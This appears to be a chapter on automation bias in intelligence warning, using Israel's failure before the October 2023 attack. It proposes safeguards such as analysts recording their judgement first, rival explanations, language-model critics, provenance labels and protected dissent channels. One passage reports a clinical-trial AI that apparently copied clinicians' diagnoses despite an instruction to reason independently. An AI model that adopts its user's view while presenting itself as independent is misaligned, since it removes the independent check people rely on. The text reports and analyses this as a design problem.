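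Other attempts to adjust people's trust have failed. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists positive or negative information about AI and found no significant difference in their diagnoses. Tatasciore and Loft gave students feedback on their trust in a program that recommended how to manage uncrewed vehicles, but it did not help. Knowledge of the subject may be more useful than a general attitude to AI. In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns, 40 students assessing loans relied less on wrong AI predictions when they had information about lending.

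The order of lessons also matters. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A course that showed only the system's failures could therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports that 32 intelligence analysts became better at telling real photographs from AI-generated ones after a 30-minute lesson. This suggests that analysts can quickly learn to spot one kind of machine output, but doubting a program that usually helps is a different skill.

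Lessons about faults also go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning models became less accurate over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data came to differ from the training data. Instructors would have to work out what the faults are after each major update, and a unit that already samples its discards would have recent examples to give them.

### Recording the analyst's judgement first

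People under pressure may forget what they learned in training. Software can build some caution into the work by hiding its answer until the analyst has recorded their own.

In warning work, the analyst could start each shift by writing down how likely an attack is in the coming week, and why. The software would save this entry before opening the list of alerts. Suppose the analyst writes 20 per cent and the list is empty. That should lower the estimate only if the software can recognise the kind of attack in question. The saved entry would show any drop in the estimate, so a superior could ask whether the software has that ability.

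Experiments support part of this idea. In a study by Agudo and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, people assessed a defendant's guilt with an AI's help. Those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues' results with radiologists and cardiologists were less clear. Seeing the AI's answer first improved diagnoses overall but made its errors more influential. Doctors who answered first either stuck to their own view or, when the AI agreed with them, came to trust it too much.

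A larger medical trial found no sign that people are more accurate when they answer before the AI does. Everett, Bunning and Chen, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 clinicians, and an AI combined the two opinions at the end. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using traditional resources. The difference between the two orders may be due to chance.

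Recording a view first may work partly by making people more attached to it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. Someone who would otherwise switch half the time would, with one more point of confidence, switch about 37 per cent of the time. The analysis was exploratory, and it controlled for whether the AI was right, so it shows that confident people keep their answers but not that they are right to do so. The habit that protected V.'s view of Hamas would also have protected the view of an officer who was sure that Hamas wanted quiet.

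The best reason to use this procedure in warning is that it keeps a dissenting view on record. An analyst who wrote down an estimate of 20 per cent before seeing an empty list can show that estimate to a superior, and investigators can later compare the entries with what happened.

The time analysts lose depends on how often the software requires an entry. Two extra minutes on each of 60 alerts would take two hours out of a shift. That could defeat the purpose, because Cao and colleagues found that people with less time for their final decision were more strongly influenced by the AI. One ten-minute entry per shift would take much less time.

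### Showing rival explanations

Recording a judgement first does not help if every analyst records the same mistaken belief. Requiring the display to show competing explanations is meant to counter such shared errors and the triage trap, in which software leaves a commander only one option to consider.

A poor design could make matters worse. On the night before the attack, officers found an innocent explanation for each of the five warning signs. A screen with a separate box for each sign would have encouraged this. A better screen would show the possible explanations side by side, such as a routine precaution, fear of an Israeli strike and preparation for an attack, and prompt analysts to judge how well each fits all five signs together. Analysts already have a pen-and-paper technique of this kind, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses.

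Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, and each sign is twice as likely before an attack as at other times. One sign raises the chance to only 2 per cent, which is easy to dismiss. Five independent signs raise it to 24 per cent. The figure would be lower if one innocent cause, such as fear of an Israeli strike, could produce several of the signs. An analyst who looks at the signs one at a time cannot judge whether they add up to a warning or share an innocent cause.

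Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before accepting a machine's answer. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which 199 people chose substitute ingredients for meals. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an ordinary explanation or a statement of uncertainty, and did about as well when the advice was right. The features most helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

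However, people disliked these features. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective versions in earlier research were often the most frustrating. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that such features may even worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. An analyst who must fill in the same boxes 60 times a shift may start pasting in the same words. Requiring rival explanations for only a few decisions, such as closing a warning or telling a commander there is no sign of an attack, would be more sensible.

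The software's explanations of its own answers are an unreliable safeguard. In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, coloured maps of what the AI had found suspicious improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps encouraged them to see disease that was not there. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who studied 731 people solving mazes, found that explanations could reduce over-reliance on AI if they were easy to use and the task was hard. A link to the few seconds of recording behind an alert might therefore help an analyst more than a paragraph justifying the score.

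### A language model as critic

A language model could draft the rival explanations and save analysts time. *Before the Action* (2026) tests how well 15 models can do this across 988 cases, and lets them use 12 techniques adapted from intelligence analysis, including Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. British officials suggested to Hughes and colleagues that AI could also challenge both human assessments and the output of other AI systems. Such a critic adds independent judgement only if it does not take its view from the analyst.

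In a clinical trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was told to reason independently even when it answered after the clinician, according to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. The researchers later checked 58 cases. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it went second, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. The sample was small, and agreement is not necessarily an error, but the difference suggests that the AI was copying the clinician despite this instruction.

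Copying weakens this check just as deference weakens a human one. If an analyst and a critic each miss 30 per cent of threats and their errors are independent, together they miss 9 per cent. If the critic instead adopts the analyst's view half the time, together they miss almost 20 per cent.

Models also have biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 language models and found behaviour consistent with human cognitive biases in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of situations. Larger models and more specific instructions reduced the problem, so newer models may do better. A model is least useful as a critic when it shares the bias that misled the analyst.

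A unit can prevent direct copying by giving the critic the evidence without the analyst's draft, then comparing the critic's assessment with the draft. The critic is still not fully independent, because it sees only what the filter let through and cannot base an objection on a call that the filter discarded. If it uses the same machine translation as the analyst, both may misread a mention of a bomb as a mention of a watermelon.

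The unit could test a critic model on 100 old assessments, half of them sound and half with known errors. It would show the model the analyst's conclusion in a random half of the cases, then count the errors the model found and the sound assessments it wrongly faulted. Famous failures, such as Israel's failure to foresee the 1973 war, would be unsuitable because the model probably already knows how they ended.

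Even a good critic produces more text for somebody to read. If the critic raised objections to all 3,000 assessments in the earlier example, the devil's advocate office could still examine only 100 of them in depth. The office might use the objections to choose which ones, as long as it also picked some at random in case the critic was overlooking a whole subject.

### Labels and statements of confidence

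These checks help commanders only if the final report includes their results. Readers of Aman's daily reports on potential targets reportedly could not tell whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, a problem that provenance labels address.

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and other data about places, already uses such a label. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency puts a standard frame with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around products that no person has touched. The label also shows whether software analysed the image or distributed the product. Software fills in these details, so the label takes analysts little time. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as the agency's director, said the label allowed commanders and the president to ask further questions.

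A fully automatic product is easy to label. But when an officer draws a conclusion from a machine-translated call, the label needs to mention both the machine translation and the officer's judgment. It should also identify the call, so that a commander does not count two reports of the same conversation as separate evidence.

An AI label does not necessarily change how people respond. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) measured support for a policy before and after people talked to a persuasive chatbot. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 with one, although 97.8 per cent of those who saw the label remembered it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found much the same for written messages about four policies. Labels can still affect other judgements, as the title of *AI labeling reduces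 the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) states. The Debrief describes the opposite risk, that readers may take an AI label as a sign of credibility. All this work concerns public communication, and a commander with time to question a report may behave differently.

A medical experiment is more encouraging, because its participants were professionals checking earlier work. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to review 220 women's mammograms after a first reading by an AI or another radiologist. In a random half of the cases, the radiologists knew which had done the first reading. They made corrections in 19.1 per cent of the cases where they knew, compared with 13.6 per cent of the others.

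The paper describes these figures as the share of the first reader's errors that the second reader corrected, but they are probably shares of all readings, because they exactly match 84 and 60 out of 440. Its summary also attributes the improvement to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but its results count cases where the second reader knew the first reader's identity, whether or not it was an AI. At least one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

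The radiologists were also better at removing false alarms than at finding cancers the first reader had missed. They removed 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of 52 missed cancers, but also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly. These figures count each breast separately and include cases with and without labels. If a label mainly makes people more sceptical of what they can see, it will do more to prevent wrongful strikes than to prevent missed warnings.

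British decision-makers seem unlikely to give machine findings too much weight when they know a machine produced them. In an exercise, Hughes and colleagues gave 16 senior officials invented findings from an AI system about a threat to an election. The officials questioned these findings more closely than they usually would other intelligence and wanted corroboration before acting. They thought AI was better at identifying events than at determining causes, and considered its findings useful mainly for starting an investigation. They knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The former Israeli officers describe commanders who gave technology too much weight, so labelling findings as machine-produced might have different effects in the two services.

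Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought a final report usually needed to say only that AI had been used. One feared that details about a tool could lead readers to give it extra weight. The study recommends keeping the report simple and supplying technical details on request. Analysts would summarise measures such as error rates under two headings, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence". They would use that rating to help choose among the standard terms for probability and confidence that British reports already use.

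A single rating can hide the system's most dangerous weakness from a commander. The machine in the earlier example, which missed most new kinds of attack, would still have an overall detection rate of 86 per cent if 95 of every 100 past cases were familiar. The report should therefore also state which kinds of attack the system has recognised in tests. If an analyst has recorded a different judgement, the report should include it, with the analyst's name and telephone number.

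## Safeguards in rules, channels and staffing

An analyst's name and telephone number on a report are useful only if the commander has time to call and a reason to do so. Better software cannot guarantee either, though rules and staffing might. However, most rules for military AI concern the person who approves a machine's recommendations rather than the analyst.

### Rules for the person who approves

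The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, who worked on that version at the Pentagon, writes in *War on the Rocks* that it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop.

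The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore doesn't cover software that translates calls or ranks messages for an analyst, including a filter that discards a call about watermelons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. That might cover programs like the Gospel, but probably not software that only sorts intelligence for warning.

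The directive may also have changed since March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as its latest update. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. Congress may also pass a bill that would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports of incidents with autonomous weapons. The bill would require human judgement too, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it does not specify what that judgement would look like.

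NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework that came with the memorandum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* recounts that the framework prohibited certain uses of AI. One prohibited use was issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. That prohibition came closest of all these American rules to requiring a provenance label.

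The new memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it holds commanders accountable for lawful use. It ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, and a training curriculum within 120. It protects the chain of command from AI suppliers who might switch off or alter a system, but it has no provision to help an analyst whose warning is stuck inside that chain.

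Britain's rule, Joint Service Publication 936, has a similar focus. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the standard in the November 2024 version is "appropriate human oversight". Someone who oversees a system has authority over what it does but may have no way to report what it missed.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is more specific about human error. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision G, under which states should train people who use or approve military AI "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". An analyst who reads filtered intercepts is a user, so the provision could help with warning if instructors taught analysts about omission errors as well as commission errors. However, it does not require anyone to listen to the analyst afterwards, and the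 declaration is a political commitment that no court enforces.

Even the protections for approvers depend on people to carry them out. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. The principles date from a 2021 memo, which the review's director described as short of "a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

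The office responsible for the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The council had no charter setting how often it should meet. A channel for warnings could lapse in the same way if nobody had the job of running it.

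The approver's role may shrink. American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A monitor is not asked for approval and must notice problems unprompted, much as an analyst must notice what a filter has missed.

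### Rules that reach the analyst

American intelligence agencies have separate rules on the quality of analysis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false reports of Iraqi weapons, Congress told the new Director of National Intelligence to have agencies' conclusions tested through alternative analysis. In 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203 made this an analytic standard, to be followed "where appropriate". An analyst who disagrees with a draft can cite the standard to get another explanation into the report. The standard helps less when nobody is writing a report on the subject that worries the analyst.

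The same 2004 law provided for an analytic ombudsman, an official who hears analysts' complaints about politicised or careless work. The ombudsman can advise, arbitrate and start an inquiry, which protects dissenters more directly than any of the rules on AI. After complaints about the analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 US election, the ombudsman reported in January 2021, two months after the vote. An inquiry at that pace can correct a habit, but it is too slow for an analyst who expects an attack within days.

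The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971, comes closer to a warning channel. It lets American diplomats send disagreements over policy to the department's leaders. Its rules forbid reprisals and have promised a full reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. In July 2021, about a month before Kabul fell, some two dozen diplomats there used it to warn that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he had read their message and replied.

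The channel got a correct warning to the top, which V. did not manage to do. But a reply at the normal pace would have arrived after the city fell, so a military version would need a much shorter deadline.

### A named recipient and a deadline

A protected channel could let any analyst send a one-page warning to a named officer outside their own chain of command. The officer would have to answer in writing within two days, or within an hour if the analyst marked the warning urgent. If no answer came, the warning would go automatically to the next person on a published list.

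Automatic forwarding matters because a superior can otherwise stop a warning by doing nothing. Suppose four superiors stand between an analyst and a commander, and each passes on 50 per cent of warnings, rejects 20 per cent, and leaves 30 per cent unanswered. Only about 6 per cent reach the commander. If unanswered warnings move up automatically, each superior stops only the 20 per cent he rejects, and about 41 per cent get through. Some superiors would respond by rejecting warnings they used to ignore, but the record would then show who rejected each warning and why.

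A deadline for replying would not have helped V. much on its own, since the lieutenant colonel did answer her and called her warning imaginary. An officer who rejects a warning should therefore have to state what evidence would change his mind and when he will look at the question again. If the lieutenant colonel had written that a full rehearsal of the plan would change his view, the report of Hamas's hostage-taking exercise would have given V. grounds to reopen the argument. A second officer should also see every rejection, so that one person who feels certain cannot close the matter alone.

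Reserved briefing time addresses the problem of the commander's full diary. As the earlier queue example showed, warnings can wait a long time when staff put machine items first. A fixed half-hour for human warnings, which staff may not fill with targets, prevents this. If nobody has a warning, the commander can use the time to phone an analyst and ask what worries them.

The half-hour suits slow dangers better than sudden ones. A warning that arrives at a random time waits an average of three and a half days for a weekly meeting and 12 hours for a daily one. Either delay would have been short enough for Jericho Wall, which was in Aman's files for more than a year. Analysts would have needed permission to interrupt in order to raise the signs from the night of 6 October in time.

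### The fear of too many warnings

A commander might object that open channels will bring many false alarms, and the objection can be right about volume. If 500 analysts each send one direct warning a year, the commander receives about ten a week, which take about an hour to hear at six minutes each. If each analyst sends one a month, the commander receives about 115 a week and needs more than 11 hours to hear them.

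A unit could limit each analyst to two direct warnings a year, which would bring at most 19 a week. The limit would give analysts a reason to save the channel for serious matters. But someone who has used both warnings might keep quiet about a third concern, so colleagues should be able to lend theirs. Having a deputy choose which warnings the commander hears would save more time, but it would restore the kind of gatekeeper the channel is supposed to bypass. If a deputy must choose, the commander should also hear a few of the rejected warnings, picked at random.

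Most warnings will still be wrong. In the earlier example of an analyst who warns readily, only one alert in 37 came before an attack. But listening to a false alarm takes a few minutes. Acting on it can do serious harm if the army recalls troops, evacuates towns or reveals a source, but a commander who has heard a warning can choose a smaller step.

By the rule used earlier, a step that uses 1 unit of resources and would save 99 if an attack is coming is worth taking when the chance of attack exceeds 1 per cent. The one-in-37 warning means a 2.7 per cent chance, which is enough to justify moving a drone or assigning a listener to a telephone line for a week, but far below the 50 per cent needed for a measure that uses as much as it would save. Commanders who think they must either ignore a warning or mobilise have good reason to resent most of the warnings they get.

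The damage false alarms do to trust is harder to avoid. The army came to see Unit 8200's alert of April 2023 as a waste, although Hamas had nearly attacked. Officers who run a warning channel should record "called off" and "never planned" as separate outcomes, and should correct old entries when new evidence appears. Otherwise an analyst who correctly reported preparations for an attack that was later called off will appear to have been wrong.

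### One place where alerts meet

Several weak warnings can justify action when one alone would not, provided somebody sees them together. Hanan Gefen, a retired brigadier general who once commanded Unit 8200, thinks such a person was the main thing missing on the night before the October 7 attack. He told Lappin in *'There was no focal point on Oct. 7'* that reports from Shin Bet, surveillance and other units were arriving separately, and that he had found nobody who put them together and said the situation had changed. Officers also considered only that night's reports, ignoring those from the days before. They had about three hours to decide, and Gefen thinks a full day's investigation would have led them to a much clearer conclusion.

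Gefen acknowledged that he had not seen what happened inside Southern Command or the Gaza Division. But the army's inquiry supports him. An IDF official told Lappin that no intelligence body at any level had made a structured assessment of the situation that night.

A desk that collects alerts from several analysts could make weak warnings more useful. Only one in 37 of the analyst's warnings is followed by an attack. If two analysts with that record assess the same week independently and both warn, the chance of an attack is 6.9 per cent. If three do, it is 17 per cent. The chances are lower if the analysts rely on the same intercepted call, so the desk has to trace each alert to its source.

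A single desk can also become a single point of failure. In October 1973 Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, had the strongest evidence in the country and withheld it for hours. The desk should therefore be required to raise alerts and have no power to block them. Each unit should keep reporting directly to its commander, with a copy to the desk. Gefen recalled that the army had already learned from 1973 to have such responses at several levels, from the division up to the Research Division.

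A desk can still fail if the officers it alerts don't think acting is their job. Lappin relays Gefen's account of Yossi Sariel's position that intelligence staff bring information and cannot tell commanders what to do. Gefen expected commanders to answer that the intelligence was not clear enough. Giving the desk authority to order a few small precautions itself, such as launching a drone, would reduce the risk that nobody acts on its warnings.

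### Specialists outside the data teams

All these channels work only if someone has noticed a danger. If the people who know Arabic and Hamas work for the data teams, their managers will tend to judge them by what those teams need, such as labelled examples and corrected transcripts. This work is useful, but it leaves little time to follow a hunch about a telephone line.

A separate group of language and regional specialists, with its own commander, budget and promotions, could set aside part of each week to listen to raw recordings that its members choose themselves. The person who reads discarded messages, described in the previous chapter, could also work in this group, where nobody would benefit from making the filter look good.

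Keeping specialists separate from engineers has drawbacks. Before its reforms, Aman suffered from a sharp divide between collectors and analysts, and the devil's advocate office lost ground partly because its staff fell behind in technical skill. Specialists who never work with engineers don't know what the software can recognise, so their doubts about it are easy to dismiss. Lending each specialist to a data team for a few months at a time would help, as long as someone outside that team still decides on the specialist's promotions.

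An army should also count the people actually in post. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had ten authorised positions but only three people, and a language section could have a similar shortage that its list of authorised positions would not show.

### A drill for warnings

Armies rehearse their response to an attack, and they can also rehearse passing on a warning by sending a test warning up the chain of command and timing it. The limits in the drill below are a proposal. The three hours allowed for a decision match the time Gefen says commanders had on the last night.

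To prepare the test, the devil's advocate office writes a one-page warning that contradicts the prevailing view of the enemy and places two related signs in other units' reports. It picks the date and hour at random, including nights and holidays. One analyst agrees to act as the sender. The superior, the alert desk and the commander do not know about the test. A safety officer near the commander does, and ends it before any order leaves the headquarters.

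| Time from start | What should happen | The step passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The analyst telephones the superior on duty | The superior answers and hears the warning |
| 30 minutes | The superior forwards it, or refuses and the analyst uses the protected channel | It reaches the alert desk by either route |
| 1 hour | The desk compares it with recent reports | The desk finds both of the related signs |
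| 90 minutes | The desk contacts the commander | The commander can say what the analyst expects, how likely it is, and that a person raised it |
| 2 hours | The commander speaks to the analyst | They talk directly, without an intermediary |
| 3 hours | The commander decides what to do | The decision and the reasons are in writing |
| 2 days | The analyst receives a reply | It names evidence that would change the decision and a date for another look |

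A unit can pass the test even if the commander disagrees with the warning. Some test warnings should be weak enough to deserve rejection, or staff will learn to forward everything. In other tests, the planners should tell the superior to refuse, so that the analyst has to use the protected channel.

A chain of people can fail often even when each person does fairly well. If each of the seven steps independently succeeds nine times in ten, the drill succeeds only 48 per cent of the time. Recording the result of each step shows which one needs fixing.

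The drill could also test the claim about automation directly. Planners would write 40 warnings and randomly assign 20 to be sent as a person's concern and 20 to be formatted as machine alerts. Suppose 16 of the machine alerts reach the commander in time but only eight of the human warnings do. If the format made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. This result would be stronger evidence of crowding out than anything published about Unit 8200, although it would describe the unit on the day of the test, not in 2023.

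Officers might start to mistake real warnings for drills, as they might with planted test cases. But with 12 drills and 500 real warnings a year, only about 2 per cent of all warnings would be drills, so it would not be sensible to guess that any given warning was one.

A larger limit of the drill is that the sender knows it is a test and risks nothing, so a good result does not show that a worried 20-year-old would dare to call. The drill also cannot change a commander's fixed belief about the enemy. It measures only whether warnings arrive, so a commander who is sure that Hamas wants quiet can pass every time.

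### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Armies have usually tried to shake fixed beliefs by appointing someone to argue against them. The United States considered this after the October 1973 war, which its own agencies had also failed to foresee. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, wanted an "automatic challenge" to consensus built into the analytic process. In January 1974 one of his staff tried playing devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts.

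Colby's staff then interviewed current and former intelligence managers, and in November 1974 set out the options, from a single temporary challenger to a new office. Most of the managers opposed a permanent arrangement. They said that a challenger drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows he is playing a part, that urgent papers leave no time for a challenge, and that policymakers would not know what to do with a contrary view nobody held. The staff also observed that managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have any effect.

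These opinions came from people whose work the critic would have challenged, and the study did not test whether challenged papers were more accurate. One official, Richard Shryock, responded to the complaint about artificiality by proposing to change the critic's purpose to helping analysts notice what they had overlooked, without involving policymakers. He thought the best critic would be an outsider who did not share the experts' preconceptions or read all the daily intelligence.

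In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, contained disputed judgements, or would have very serious consequences if wrong. No record shows that Colby acted on it. Later American bodies adopted parts of the idea, including a review panel from 1977 and the CIA's Red Cell, which then-director George Tenet ordered two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1982 the review panel called the record of devil's advocacy mixed and recommended a trial on one or two subjects.

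Laboratory research gives some support to the managers' complaint. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that heard a minority view from someone who believed it with groups that heard it from someone assigned to argue it. Sincere dissent led people to think more originally, while the assigned critic tended to make them think of more reasons for the view they already held. In a 2002 experiment with employees and managers, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that an assigned critic reduced groups' preference for information that agreed with their view, but that genuine disagreement reduced it more.

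Those groups worked on short tasks with strangers, whereas a devil's advocate office works with the same analysts for years and may come to believe its own arguments. Still, the results suggest that bringing real disagreement to a commander works better than simulating it in exercises. One discouraging example of simulated disagreement is from September 2023, when red teams ordered to doubt that Hamas was deterred largely agreed that it was.

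An assigned critic has protection that most sincere dissenters lack. Wilson's plan linked the two by also having the devil's advocate seek out other dissenters and represent their views. An office with that duty in 2023 would have had to look for people like V. instead of choosing its subjects from finished assessments.

### What Israel has changed since 2023

The army's intelligence inquiry concluded in February 2025 that Aman must redefine its mission around early warning and encourage openness and scepticism. Aman's leader, Aharon Haliva, had already left in August 2024. His successor, Shlomi Binder, had run operations on the night of the attack.

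The reported reforms deal more with staff knowledge than with channels for warnings. According to Israeli press reports of July 2025, Aman planned to teach all its staff about Islam and half of them Arabic, and to reopen a department that had promoted Arabic in schools. The plan addresses the inquiry's criticism that well-trained technicians did not understand committed Islamists, but a course will not replace ten years of listening to the same men. Roll wrote in June 2025 that reform of the structure of Israeli intelligence had so far amounted to "only very timid initial steps".

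The larger change is that Israel relies less on warning. An IDF official told Lappin that the first lesson of the inquiries was to remove threats near the border, even if that ends a temporary quiet. Roll sees the same approach in Syria, where Israel has intervened more than ever without being sure what the new leaders intend. Israel has lowered the threshold discussed earlier and now acts on weaker evidence. It will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, which may now lead it to bomb people who were planning no attack.

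### Taking strategic warning away from the army

Some reformers would instead change who gives the warning. In 1963 a committee first recommended an intelligence adviser for the prime minister and a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry, eleven years before the Agranat Commission made similar proposals. In 2004 a parliamentary inquiry into intelligence on Iraq and Libya proposed that the Mossad take over political assessments, leaving Aman to judge enemies' military capabilities and warn of war on that basis. Another committee later proposed an intelligence staff to work alongside the prime minister and cabinet.

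Roll attributes the lack of change mainly to inertia, Aman's opposition and politicians' indifference. He cites Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad in 1973 and correctly warned of that year's war. According to Zamir, the ministers Shimon Peres and Yigal Alon did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much power over intelligence, and Rabin did not think the matter was worth a quarrel.

There are also reasonable arguments for leaving the job with Aman. Most threats to Israel are military and close by, and Shmuel Even and Amos Granit, two former Aman officers, argue that building a civilian replacement would be expensive. They prefer a coordinator who would make the agencies work together but would not issue assessments. Roll does not call for Aman's removal either, but wants an official commission to examine the question.

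*Israel's Intelligence Agencies and Military Need More Civilian Oversight*, an opinion piece from the Jerusalem policy institute JPPI, proposes a civilian director over all the agencies, on the American model. The director would coordinate them and challenge false beliefs like the one that kept them from seeing the October attack coming. A civilian whose career does not depend on the chief of staff could ask blunter questions than an officer could.

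But Shin Bet, a civilian service that answers to the prime minister, made the same mistake as the army. It shared responsibility for analysis of Gaza, and on the night before the attack it judged that Hamas did not want a fight. Roll adds that Israel's political leaders held the same belief and were to a considerable extent its source. A director appointed by those leaders might have shared it too.

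None of these proposals includes a way for a non-commissioned officer to reach the new director. Her warning would still start in Unit 8200 and pass through the same superiors, unless the law creating the post also gave junior analysts the right to write to the director and required the director to answer.
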